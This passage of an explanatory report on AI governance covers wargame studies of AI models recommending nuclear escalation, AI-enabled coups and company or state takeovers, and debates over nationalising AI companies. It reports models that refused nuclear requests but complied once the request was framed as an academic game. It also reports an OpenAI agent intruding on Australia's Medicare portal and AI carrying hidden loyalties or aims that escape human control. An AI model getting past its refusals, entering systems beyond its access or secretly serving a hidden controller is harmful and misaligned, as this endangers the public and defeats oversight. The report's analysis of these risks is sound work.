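|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or use | 8–23% | 74–98% | 93–100% |
| Nuclear use | Under 2% | Under 28% | 64–86% |

The number of turns can therefore explain most of the difference in threats, but much less of the difference in nuclear use. In Payne's games, an opponent could answer force with more force, and the scoring rewarded whoever went further. The benchmark had no opponent and nothing to win, and a model could recommend no escalation without losing territory on the next turn.

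Differences between models are a weaker explanation. The studies used different versions of Claude and Gemini, but both used GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on the benchmark, but reached the tactical level in 9 of its 14 performances in Payne's study. A government that tested a model only with single questions could easily miss how it behaves in a long exchange with an enemy.

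### What simulations cannot show

Neither study tested a system that an army uses. The Pentagon's models run on classified networks with their own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such systems may behave differently. Officers also read the output, and they may reject a foolish suggestion or ask for better options, but they may also trust it too much. Neither study measured how officers respond to the output or had people play the same scenarios, so the results do not show that the models are more dangerous than human advisers.

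Models may also distinguish games from reality, so a model that destroys an invented city might not recommend destroying a real one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when researchers asked them directly about launching nuclear weapons. When the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game about a fictional resource, all nine models took part. A model that refuses a direct request may therefore comply if a military planner calls the task an exercise.

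The same study changed only the language of the prompts. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. This suggests that two allied governments could ask the same model about the same crisis and receive different advice.

The results may also be out of date. Payne used a version of Claude from May 2025, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. Newer models may be better at finding a compromise or at winning by deception, and neither study can show which. The lessons about testing are more lasting. Researchers should repeat questions, vary the country and the language, and include deadlines and opponents that respond.

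### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

This commitment would rule out a computer that launches missiles on its own, but not the use of AI to write the intelligence summary in which a president reads that an attack is coming, or to draw up the list of possible responses. Other governments cannot easily check whether a state is honoring it, because the software is secret. The commitment also does not apply to conventional strikes, which could start a war that later turns nuclear.

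Human control can also become a formality. Officers supposedly reviewed every target in Iran, but Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, warned that people may rely on the machine's output. A useful rule would have to require that reviewers have enough time, independent information and a real chance to say no. These conditions are much harder to define than the presence of a person.

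Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not promise that it would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted those negotiations to start in 2026. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Activists also blamed the United States.

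The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a weapons convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. This gives the most influence to the states with the least interest in limits. An accord might also leave out systems like Maven, because its operators approve each strike. It could still be valuable if it came before autonomous weapons spread widely, and activists say armies have used autonomous attack drones only in select cases so far.

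### How much depends on states

Companies supply most of this technology. Palantir's contract for Maven has a ceiling of more than $1 billion, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. How these companies train their models could influence the advice commanders receive. If Payne is right about GPT-5.2, OpenAI's use of raters to make a commercial product more agreeable also affected how readily it would use force in a simulated war.

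A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's restraint. In the benchmark, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE chose them least often, though all three are Chinese. Rival armies could end up with similar models, since several of the best Chinese ones are free to download. Similar models would not necessarily prevent war. When Payne had Claude play itself, both sides escalated quickly and the game ended within seven turns.

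But a supplier usually doesn't decide how fast an army strikes or how carefully it checks. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". A company could offer such features anyway, but it has little commercial reason to do so if its customer wants speed. The profit motive then reinforces the state's preference for speed.

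A company's AI could also start a crisis without any army using it. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal intruded on an American ally. If an American company's agent instead entered a Chinese or Russian military network during a confrontation, officials there might assume that Washington had ordered it. They would have little time to investigate, and the company might not be able to explain what had happened, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare intrusion suggests.

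Even then, a government would have to decide to respond with force, or have automated that response beforehand. The danger of war therefore depends mostly on what states decide, but not on whether a state owns the AI. An army that rents a company's model and gives its officers a few minutes to approve each strike could be more dangerous than one that builds its own model and gives them a day.

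## Who could use advanced AI to seize power

A head of state or company executive who controlled advanced AI might use it to take over a country and keep power permanently. This could happen without a crash or a war, so a comparison of only those two harms would omit it. It could also happen without a malfunction, because the AI could be doing exactly what its controller wanted.

This harm matters mainly because it could be permanent. Dictatorships have ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of the people who carried out their orders. Automated enforcers might never change sides, and they could keep applying a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

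### The people a ruler needs

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Most civil servants refused to take his orders, a general strike cut off the city's transport and power, and Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and within hours voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did little to carry out their orders.

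Some invented numbers illustrate how AI could weaken this check. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each of whom independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of them, the chance rises to 0.8^3, or about 51%. A smaller plot is also easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of talking, a plot of 100 people stays secret 13% of the time and a plot of ten stays secret 82% of the time.

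During a coup, military officers watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. Copies of one AI model would act even more alike, so they would probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. An army of AI systems that reliably refused such orders could therefore be a better safeguard against a coup than human soldiers, but an army of systems loyal to one person would be no safeguard.

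Autocrats have a reason to want such systems. Fortune's (2026) analysis of why some autocracies become more violent after opening their economies points out that rulers who lose the support of the party officials and officers around them risk a coup. Rulers often protect themselves by choosing loyal subordinates over able ones, and so govern badly. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises an argument he made with Bruce Schneier that AI could remove this trade-off by monitoring officials more closely or replacing them. Last year Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

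### How AI could help a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the best-known account of the danger, describes AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Openly loyal AI systems would replace soldiers and officials and obey whoever is at the top. This could look ordinary, since armies are supposed to follow a chain of command. The danger is that the systems would obey a leader even when an order exceeds the powers of the leader's office.

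An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. Its controller could wait until a government had adopted the system widely before using that loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that foreign enemies could gain similar control by hacking an automated army, because a cyberattack can take over weapons as well as disable them.

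With exclusive access, a small group would have the work of millions of expert planners, engineers and analysts, and its opponents would have nothing comparable. How much this matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. For a six-month lead, that gives:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
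|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, uses this reasoning to argue that the small gaps between today's leading companies could become enormous once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Other people would then need the leading company's own AI to protect themselves from it. The company could sell the AI to the army and the police while keeping it secretly loyal to the company, or keep it in-house and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Both scenarios assume that AI research can keep accelerating without running short of chips, data or time for experiments.

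Anyone who attempted such a coup would also have to trust the AI. Removing the people who could disobey would leave few people who could notice that the system had aims of its own, so an attempted human takeover could end with humans losing control of the AI.

### A head of state and an executive compared

| | Head of state | Company executive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can give lawful orders and may have emergency powers | Has none over the public and answers to a board and the courts |
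| Command of force | Army, police and intelligence services | None, unless AI provides it |
| Technical access | Usually depends on companies and contractors | Direct access to unreleased models and the staff who train them |
| Secrecy | Can classify a project and prosecute leakers | Can keep a model internal, but the state can demand records |
| Who would notice | Officials, soldiers, legislators and foreign spies | Engineers, outside evaluators and the government |

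Openly loyal AI suits a head of state much better than a company executive, who has no army to automate. A president can order the army to buy obedient systems, and each purchase may be legal.

Hidden loyalties are easier for a company executive to build into a model than for a president, because the company trains it. A president would need help from engineers, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. The appeals court's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work is a mild version of the same concern, though there is no evidence that Anthropic wanted any limits beyond those it had published.

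By default, a company's executives have exclusive access to each new model until they release it. But a government can take that advantage away, as US officials did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A president could also give this advantage to political allies, and Conner fears that the licensing system that followed could be abused in this way.

A head of state and a company executive might work together, since the first could provide legal authority and soldiers and the second could provide the technology. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) ranks this partnership in a democracy as one of the two most likely routes, the other being an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. The post puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only company leaders account for about 8 of those percentage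 points, and most of the risk involves a head of government.

These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. A company ranks lower than a government because it has to overcome its own government, which can see it becoming powerful and has the means to stop it. That reasoning is also easier to check than the percentages.

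Cotra's scenario depends on the government acting too late. One reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding whom the AI should obey. Events in 2026 give some support to both views. The export order in June showed that the government could act quickly against a company, but the intrusions by OpenAI's agents went unnoticed, which suggests that officials might not detect a much more careful plot.

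### A project that becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI could end up ruling the world even if nobody had planned a coup. The argument goes like this:

- Someone has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows when its written principles are unclear. By default, this is the project's governing board.
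- If AGI speeds up research enough, it soon leads to superintelligence.
- The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers and prevent anyone else from building a rival system.
- At that point, other people would have power only if the project chose to share it.

How far this goes depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much of that progress the project can make without outside suppliers. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, for the same reason nonplus gives. Other countries could restrain a government's project, but only by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply.

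Forethought nevertheless concludes that it is better for a government to lead the project if this scenario is a serious possibility. Company boards have never had to govern a population, and a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AI obeyed him. If a company did get close, its government would probably take over anyway, in a hurry.

The note favors a temporary coalition of democracies, in which other members could resist a government that became authoritarian. One reason it gives is that replacing one ruler with 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, whereas expanding representation from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people multiplies it by little more than ten. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to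 govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

Billions of people outside the coalition might not find this persuasive. Forethought expects that excluded countries could respond by stealing the model, attacking the project or cutting corners on safety in their own projects, so it recommends promising them major benefits and respect for their sovereignty. But a government with overwhelming power could break that promise. Forethought holds these conclusions tentatively and does not claim that a government-led project is best when all other risks are considered.

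### From wealth to political power

A company could also gain power slowly and legally. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, companies that replace people will have more money to influence laws and public opinion. Favourable laws then help these companies replace more people and earn more money.

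Governments could also become less responsive as AI replaces workers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, much as some oil-rich monarchies can ignore public opinion because they don't depend on income tax. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. This could happen without anyone wanting a dictatorship, because executives who refuse to replace workers may lose business to those who agree. The executives could eventually lose their influence too.

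AI companies are already creating great fortunes. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner, in which about 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion after the first day of trading, slightly more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households. The comparison is evidence of inequality more than of power, because the shares belong to thousands of people with different politics and many poor households have debts that cancel out what they own.

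AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. No company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion is about 0.04%. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach 1% in about three years.

But political influence can grow faster than revenue. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe the leading AI companies as building a national structure to govern themselves. Görgen views September's White House accord as the moment when self-regulation became state policy. The accord is a real gain for the companies, but the president agreed to it, and Congress could replace it with binding law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably requires every argument about concentrated power to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the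 usual ways of correcting it fail. For the slow route, the claim that they will fail is still mostly a prediction.

### What could stop a takeover

Rival AI projects mainly restrain companies. If several firms have similar systems, a government can use one firm's AI to inspect another's, and no executive has a monopoly to exploit. This works less well when progress is fast, since a three-month lead means an eightfold advantage if capability doubles every month. Cotra also warns that keeping companies at similar capabilities would intensify the race and leave less time for safety. Rivals restrain a head of state less, because the same government can give orders to all the companies in its territory. Foreign competitors might keep a ruler from dominating the world, but they would not necessarily free the people in the ruler's own country.

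Slow adoption protects against anyone who needs AI to be widespread before they can seize power. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will run half of federal government operations within two years, but announcing this is easier than doing it. Mona Jensen (2026) reports in *Klar eller ej* that the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, has cut almost 40% of its staff and plans to automate a million hours of work each year. That is only about 500 full-time jobs. Slow adoption would not stop a project that kept its AI to itself, and might help it by leaving everyone else further behind.

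Dependence on electricity restrains companies more than states. A large data centre is easy to find, and a government can cut off its power, but a head of state usually controls the grid. Dependence on chips can restrain both, because no country makes the most advanced ones alone. But cutting off new supplies takes time to have an effect, because chips already in a data centre keep working for years.

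Many autocracies also depend on foreign companies to run the AI itself. Gunitsky cites a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate under American law. A ruler who relied on such a system could suddenly lose access to it if the US government issued another order like the one in June.

Resistance inside institutions matters most for heads of state, who have to work through those institutions. In China, for example, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was watching. Nagawa (2026) is less optimistic about democracies, arguing in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials who delay, leak or refuse have long protected democracy, and that AI surveillance will expose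 them unless they get new legal protection.

Even when AI finds a regime's opponents, people still have to arrest them, and Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), which Lian wrote with Anastasopoulos, describes built-in weaknesses of AI repression, including a trade-off between false alarms and missed opponents. If a system wrongly flags 1% of a million loyal citizens, the police have 10,000 innocent people to investigate, but a stricter test would miss more real opponents.

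Experience so far supports some of this scepticism. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* observes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests, although surveillance may prevent other protests. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, adds that citizens also use AI to organise and expose corruption. But this evidence concerns software that helps human police, so we can infer little from it about a state whose AI systems could make the arrests themselves.

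Gunitsky's main objection applies even to a more automated state. A ruler who replaces thousands of officials comes to depend on a few engineers whose work he cannot judge. They could hide a threat from him or delay a warning while a rival moved against him. Russia seems to understand the value of such workers, since it exempted technology workers from conscription after many fled in 2022. The ruler's dependence may not protect the public, because the engineers could seize power themselves or sell their help to someone else. His dependence would also shrink if AI systems could maintain themselves, which one prominent researcher told Gunitsky would happen soon.

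Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law instead of the company. Independent inspectors would check both. The first rule would end companies' exclusive access to models, but it could also put dangerous hacking tools on sale. The June export order made access more exclusive, because customers lost models that Anthropic kept.

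Training AI to obey the law would restrain a company executive more than a head of state, who may be able to change the law or declare an emergency. Yoon's martial law decree, for example, was an official order from an elected president. An AI system guarding the South Korean parliament that night would have had to decide whether to let lawmakers in to vote on the decree.

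## What would change if control moved from companies to government

Moving control from companies to government would have the largest effect if it led to *centralisation*, the merging of several AI projects into one, usually under a government. Centralisation would probably reduce racing between American companies, but it would also give a few people much more power. It could intensify or ease the race with China, and it could make the theft of AI models more or less likely.

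### From regulation to a single state project

Most proposals fall into one of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who owns the AI | Who directs development | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under regulation | Investors | Executives, within the law | Anyone the company will sell to |
| Companies under government direction ("soft nationalisation") | Investors | Executives, subject to government orders | Customers the government allows, often with the state first in line |
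| Public-private partnership | Companies and one or more governments | A joint body, probably with a government having the final say | Public agencies and companies, on agreed terms |
| One state project | The state, or companies under its orders | Officials | Public agencies, and others by permission |

In late 2026, the United States was somewhere between the first two. Companies still owned and ran their projects, but de facto licensing gave officials a say over who could use new models.

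The Pentagon had threatened to go further in its dispute with Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei in February that he could use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Congress passed the act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) explains. It mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Rozenshtein thinks whether the act applies depends on what the government demands. For example, a demand for faster delivery of an existing model would fit the law more easily than a demand to retrain one.

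Plans for public ownership vary widely. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that Altman had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company. Senator Sanders wants 50%, which the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* valued at about $2.5 trillion for the top seven companies. At the same prices, 5% would be worth about $250 billion.

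A stake can also give officials a say in particular business decisions. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects into one.

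If the government merged the companies into one project, there would probably be less racing, because the project would have no Western rival, though teams inside it might still compete. But competition between companies can improve safety if they scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or sell safer products to customers who can tell they are safer. Regulation could also slow the companies without merging them, so the benefit of merging depends on how well the government would otherwise have regulated them.

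**Racing with China** could increase or decrease. Pooling computing power might extend the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work later. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and merging them gains another six. The merged project could then pause for almost a year and stay ahead. If China responds by merging its own projects and also gains six months, the lead stays at six months and both countries reach dangerous systems sooner.

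Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. Even with a long lead, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

**Concentration of power** would increase. A single government project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no competitive pressure to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president has more time for one project than for five. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But the government could later reverse these policies, so they would be a less reliable check than competition, which forces companies to keep selling to survive.

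**Protection against theft** could improve or get worse. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But some of the risk depends on the total number of people and buildings, and a more valuable target would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive.

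Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, because it has seen no convincing way to stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power. It also thinks regulation could curb much of the racing between companies, and the government could protect several projects from theft. It calls all of this very uncertain.

The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and has not modelled the trade-off, but it can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that with several projects there is an 8% chance of an AI takeover and a 4% chance that a person or small group seizes permanent power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If merging the projects cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter, or two percentage points, it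 is worthwhile only if the risk of a human takeover stays below 6%. If the risk of an AI takeover starts at 40% instead, the same cut is ten points, and merging is worthwhile as long as the risk of a human takeover stays below 14%. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is a greater risk than Forethought does could therefore accept the rest of its reasoning and still favour a single project.

Forethought also disputes that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support two developers. Designs between the extremes are also possible. A central project could train and test the basic models and leave private companies to adapt and sell them, or several companies could keep their own projects but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

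### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government will lead AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without researchers becoming soldiers or civil servants. Once the most dangerous period has passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

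Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of theft alone requires a government project, because no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence. Staff would need strict vetting and constant monitoring, and the state would have to guard the data centres.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives some support for the view that government control would improve security. In 2024, when it was written, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the top two protect against a determined state. To reach those, employees might have to work in windowless rooms and tell investigators about their finances and drug use. A company that required this alone would struggle to recruit, so the government would probably have to require it of every competitor.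 This supports making security compulsory, but the government could do that for several companies without merging them.

Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command what could become the most powerful weapon in the world. He says courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance of AI companies failed the first time it was tested. He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

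This is a strong argument against trusting companies, but it relies on checks that AI could weaken. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a chief executive could carry out a coup without employees' help once AI has replaced most of them. A president with automated forces might not need officers' help either.

His argument about safety depends on events moving quickly. He expects a year in which the situation changes every week, and leaders must decide whether to delay a training run by three months just as they learn that China has stolen the model. He doubts ordinary regulation could keep up. Forethought lists the failure of regulation among the main ways its own conclusion could be wrong. In June 2026, the government showed that it could withdraw models quickly without owning their developer, but that was a simple order, whereas he expects a year of difficult technical decisions.

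The two sides also disagree about China. Aschenbrenner assumes that authoritarian rivals will race anyway, and concludes that a united Western effort is the best way to gain a safe lead. Forethought expects the merger to speed China up, and Katzke and Futerman warn that it could provoke an attack.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has so far been more accurate in its general direction than in its details. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and officials have become much more involved. But they have relied on export controls, contracts and voluntary standards, and the leading companies were still separate in early December 2026.

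### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping development in companies but letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but it would promise not to seize them. Rival countries could invest too, which would give them a share of the profits and some reason not to sabotage the work. Bostrom thinks the present system already resembles this model. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 brought the system closer to it.

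The promise not to seize a company would need safeguards, because a successful AGI company would be very tempting to seize. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and even remote switches that foreign governments control. For example, nine countries could each hold a key, and the American data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending approval, so any six could shut the centres down by refusing.

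Bostrom argues that shareholder ownership of AI would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership, which is slightly less unequal but still extreme.

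That comparison is more convincing for profits than for control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. He chose these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to distribute votes widely. But if founders' shares made up 1% of all shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

Bostrom also claims that his model would create a kind of dual veto. A dangerous plan would need the support of both the company and the host government, whereas a state project would need only the government's. The obvious objection is that they may want the same thing. Suppose each would approve half of all dangerous plans. If they decide independently, only 25% of those plans go ahead. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is:

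0.5² + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 45%

The second veto then does little, since a single one would have let 50% through.

Several features of the model could make the two decisions less separate. The government might own shares, tax the profits, subsidize the company or hold back its competitors. Bostrom wants politicians and other powerful people to invest so that they will oppose a seizure, but the same investments could make them oppose a costly safety rule. The R Street Institute quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that regulators come to identify the public's interest with that of the companies they rely on. Kahn later ran the agency that regulated American airlines and concluded that the best solution was to abolish it.

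If there are several AI companies, a government refused by one can go to another, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. A single company could refuse more effectively, but it would also have much more power of its own. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

### Seven tests for a project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares a private project, a national one, and a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allies. It ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria:

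| Criterion | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders cannot steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it tests AI rigorously before using it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by whoever runs it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
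| Feasible: it could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 10 |

The totals, which are not in the paper, give every criterion equal weight, and private and national projects tie. National projects rank better on legitimacy, security and safety, while private ones rank better on racing, peace, misuse and feasibility. Racing and peace overlap, since other states' fear of a national project drives both. Counting them as one criterion would put the national project ahead, with a total of 13 against 14. The ranks are one researcher's judgements and do not show how large each difference is.

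The allied partnership scores far better overall than the other options, although its poor score for feasibility could outweigh its advantages. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies share costs and get different levels of access. That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. Allies could contribute money, researchers and electricity, as well as the chip-making industries of Taiwan and the Netherlands. Involving so many partners would also make it harder for a president to plan a surprise attack in secret, which might reassure China.

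The United States would probably still make the final decisions, however. The allies would expect to be able to object and withdraw, but would have no formal veto. The partnership's advantages in preventing misuse and preserving peace therefore depend on whether the United States would still need its partners once the first successful system was running.

### Safeguards inside a state project

If a government did create a single project, its internal rules would affect the risk as much as its ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safeguards without endorsing centralisation:

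- channels that carry warnings and dissent quickly to the top;
- rules for pausing work;
- a board with legal power to refuse;
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk;
- a group that tracks foreign projects and plans for crises;
- research into ways to verify international agreements;
- limits on the use of AI to speed up AI research.

The pause rules would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide the hardest cases. A large majority of the board would also have to approve each major step, including the start of training, any use of the model inside the project, and any new access to data or computers. Before each vote, the technical staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able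 to produce such evidence for very advanced models in time, so she expects pauses to be necessary.

One advantage of a single government project is that it could apply the same safety standard to everything, because it would have no domestic competitors. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, let the company weaken its own requirements if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. Fear of China could still weaken the government's standard, and a president who wanted to go faster might try to replace the board, even if Congress had given the board legal authority.

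Most of these safeguards do not depend on state ownership. Congress could require companies to protect dissenters, let staff stop dangerous work, and justify each new training run to an independent board. The case for a state project therefore rests on whether a government would enforce such rules on itself more reliably than on companies.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Nationalisation became a mainstream subject in 2026. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", according to Fortune (2026). Supporters of public control disagree about whether its purpose is safety, fairness or democratic power.

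In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act. That act gives government orders priority, but it does not clearly allow the state to take whole companies, and the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the state takes private property. Seizure could also cause the kind of crash people already fear from AI investment, because technology companies made up around a third of the S&P 500's value in 2024.

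A deeper disagreement is whether state ownership would give the public any control. Ackerman worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but a president who seized the companies could give their models to that same security state. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public helped to build AI and should own it, especially if taxpayers have to rescue the industry. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), also in Jacobin, replies that AI's purpose is to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. A public agency could choose different aims, but only if someone also gave it new instructions.

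Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if they failed in the market. They would turn the research side into national laboratories and run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Their plan depends on whether Congress would pay for it. If losses continued at the third-quarter rate, OpenAI alone would need about $44 billion a year, more than a fifth of the $200 billion Congress currently provides for all research and development. A public laboratory could spend less by training fewer models, which Schneier and Sanders would welcome.

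The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett make a more limited case in *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast from the Singaporean bank DBS, where Baig is chief economist. They discuss whether the public sector should hold a substantial stake in AI companies. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their reasons: advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or design a deadly pathogen, a few companies could turn their wealth into political power, and public money paid for much of the early research. Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear technology, which states control because it has both peaceful and military uses.

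Khanna replies that inspectors can guard uranium, but nobody can control code that people have already downloaded. He thinks the argument for public control is strongest for the most advanced models and weak for chips, data centres and ordinary applications. Which side is right depends on how easily dangerous capabilities spread. Training the best models requires scarce equipment, and many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide. The nuclear comparison therefore works quite well before a developer releases a model's weights and badly afterwards. Free Chinese models are only months behind the leaders, so controlling American companies might delay the spread of a dangerous capability without preventing it.

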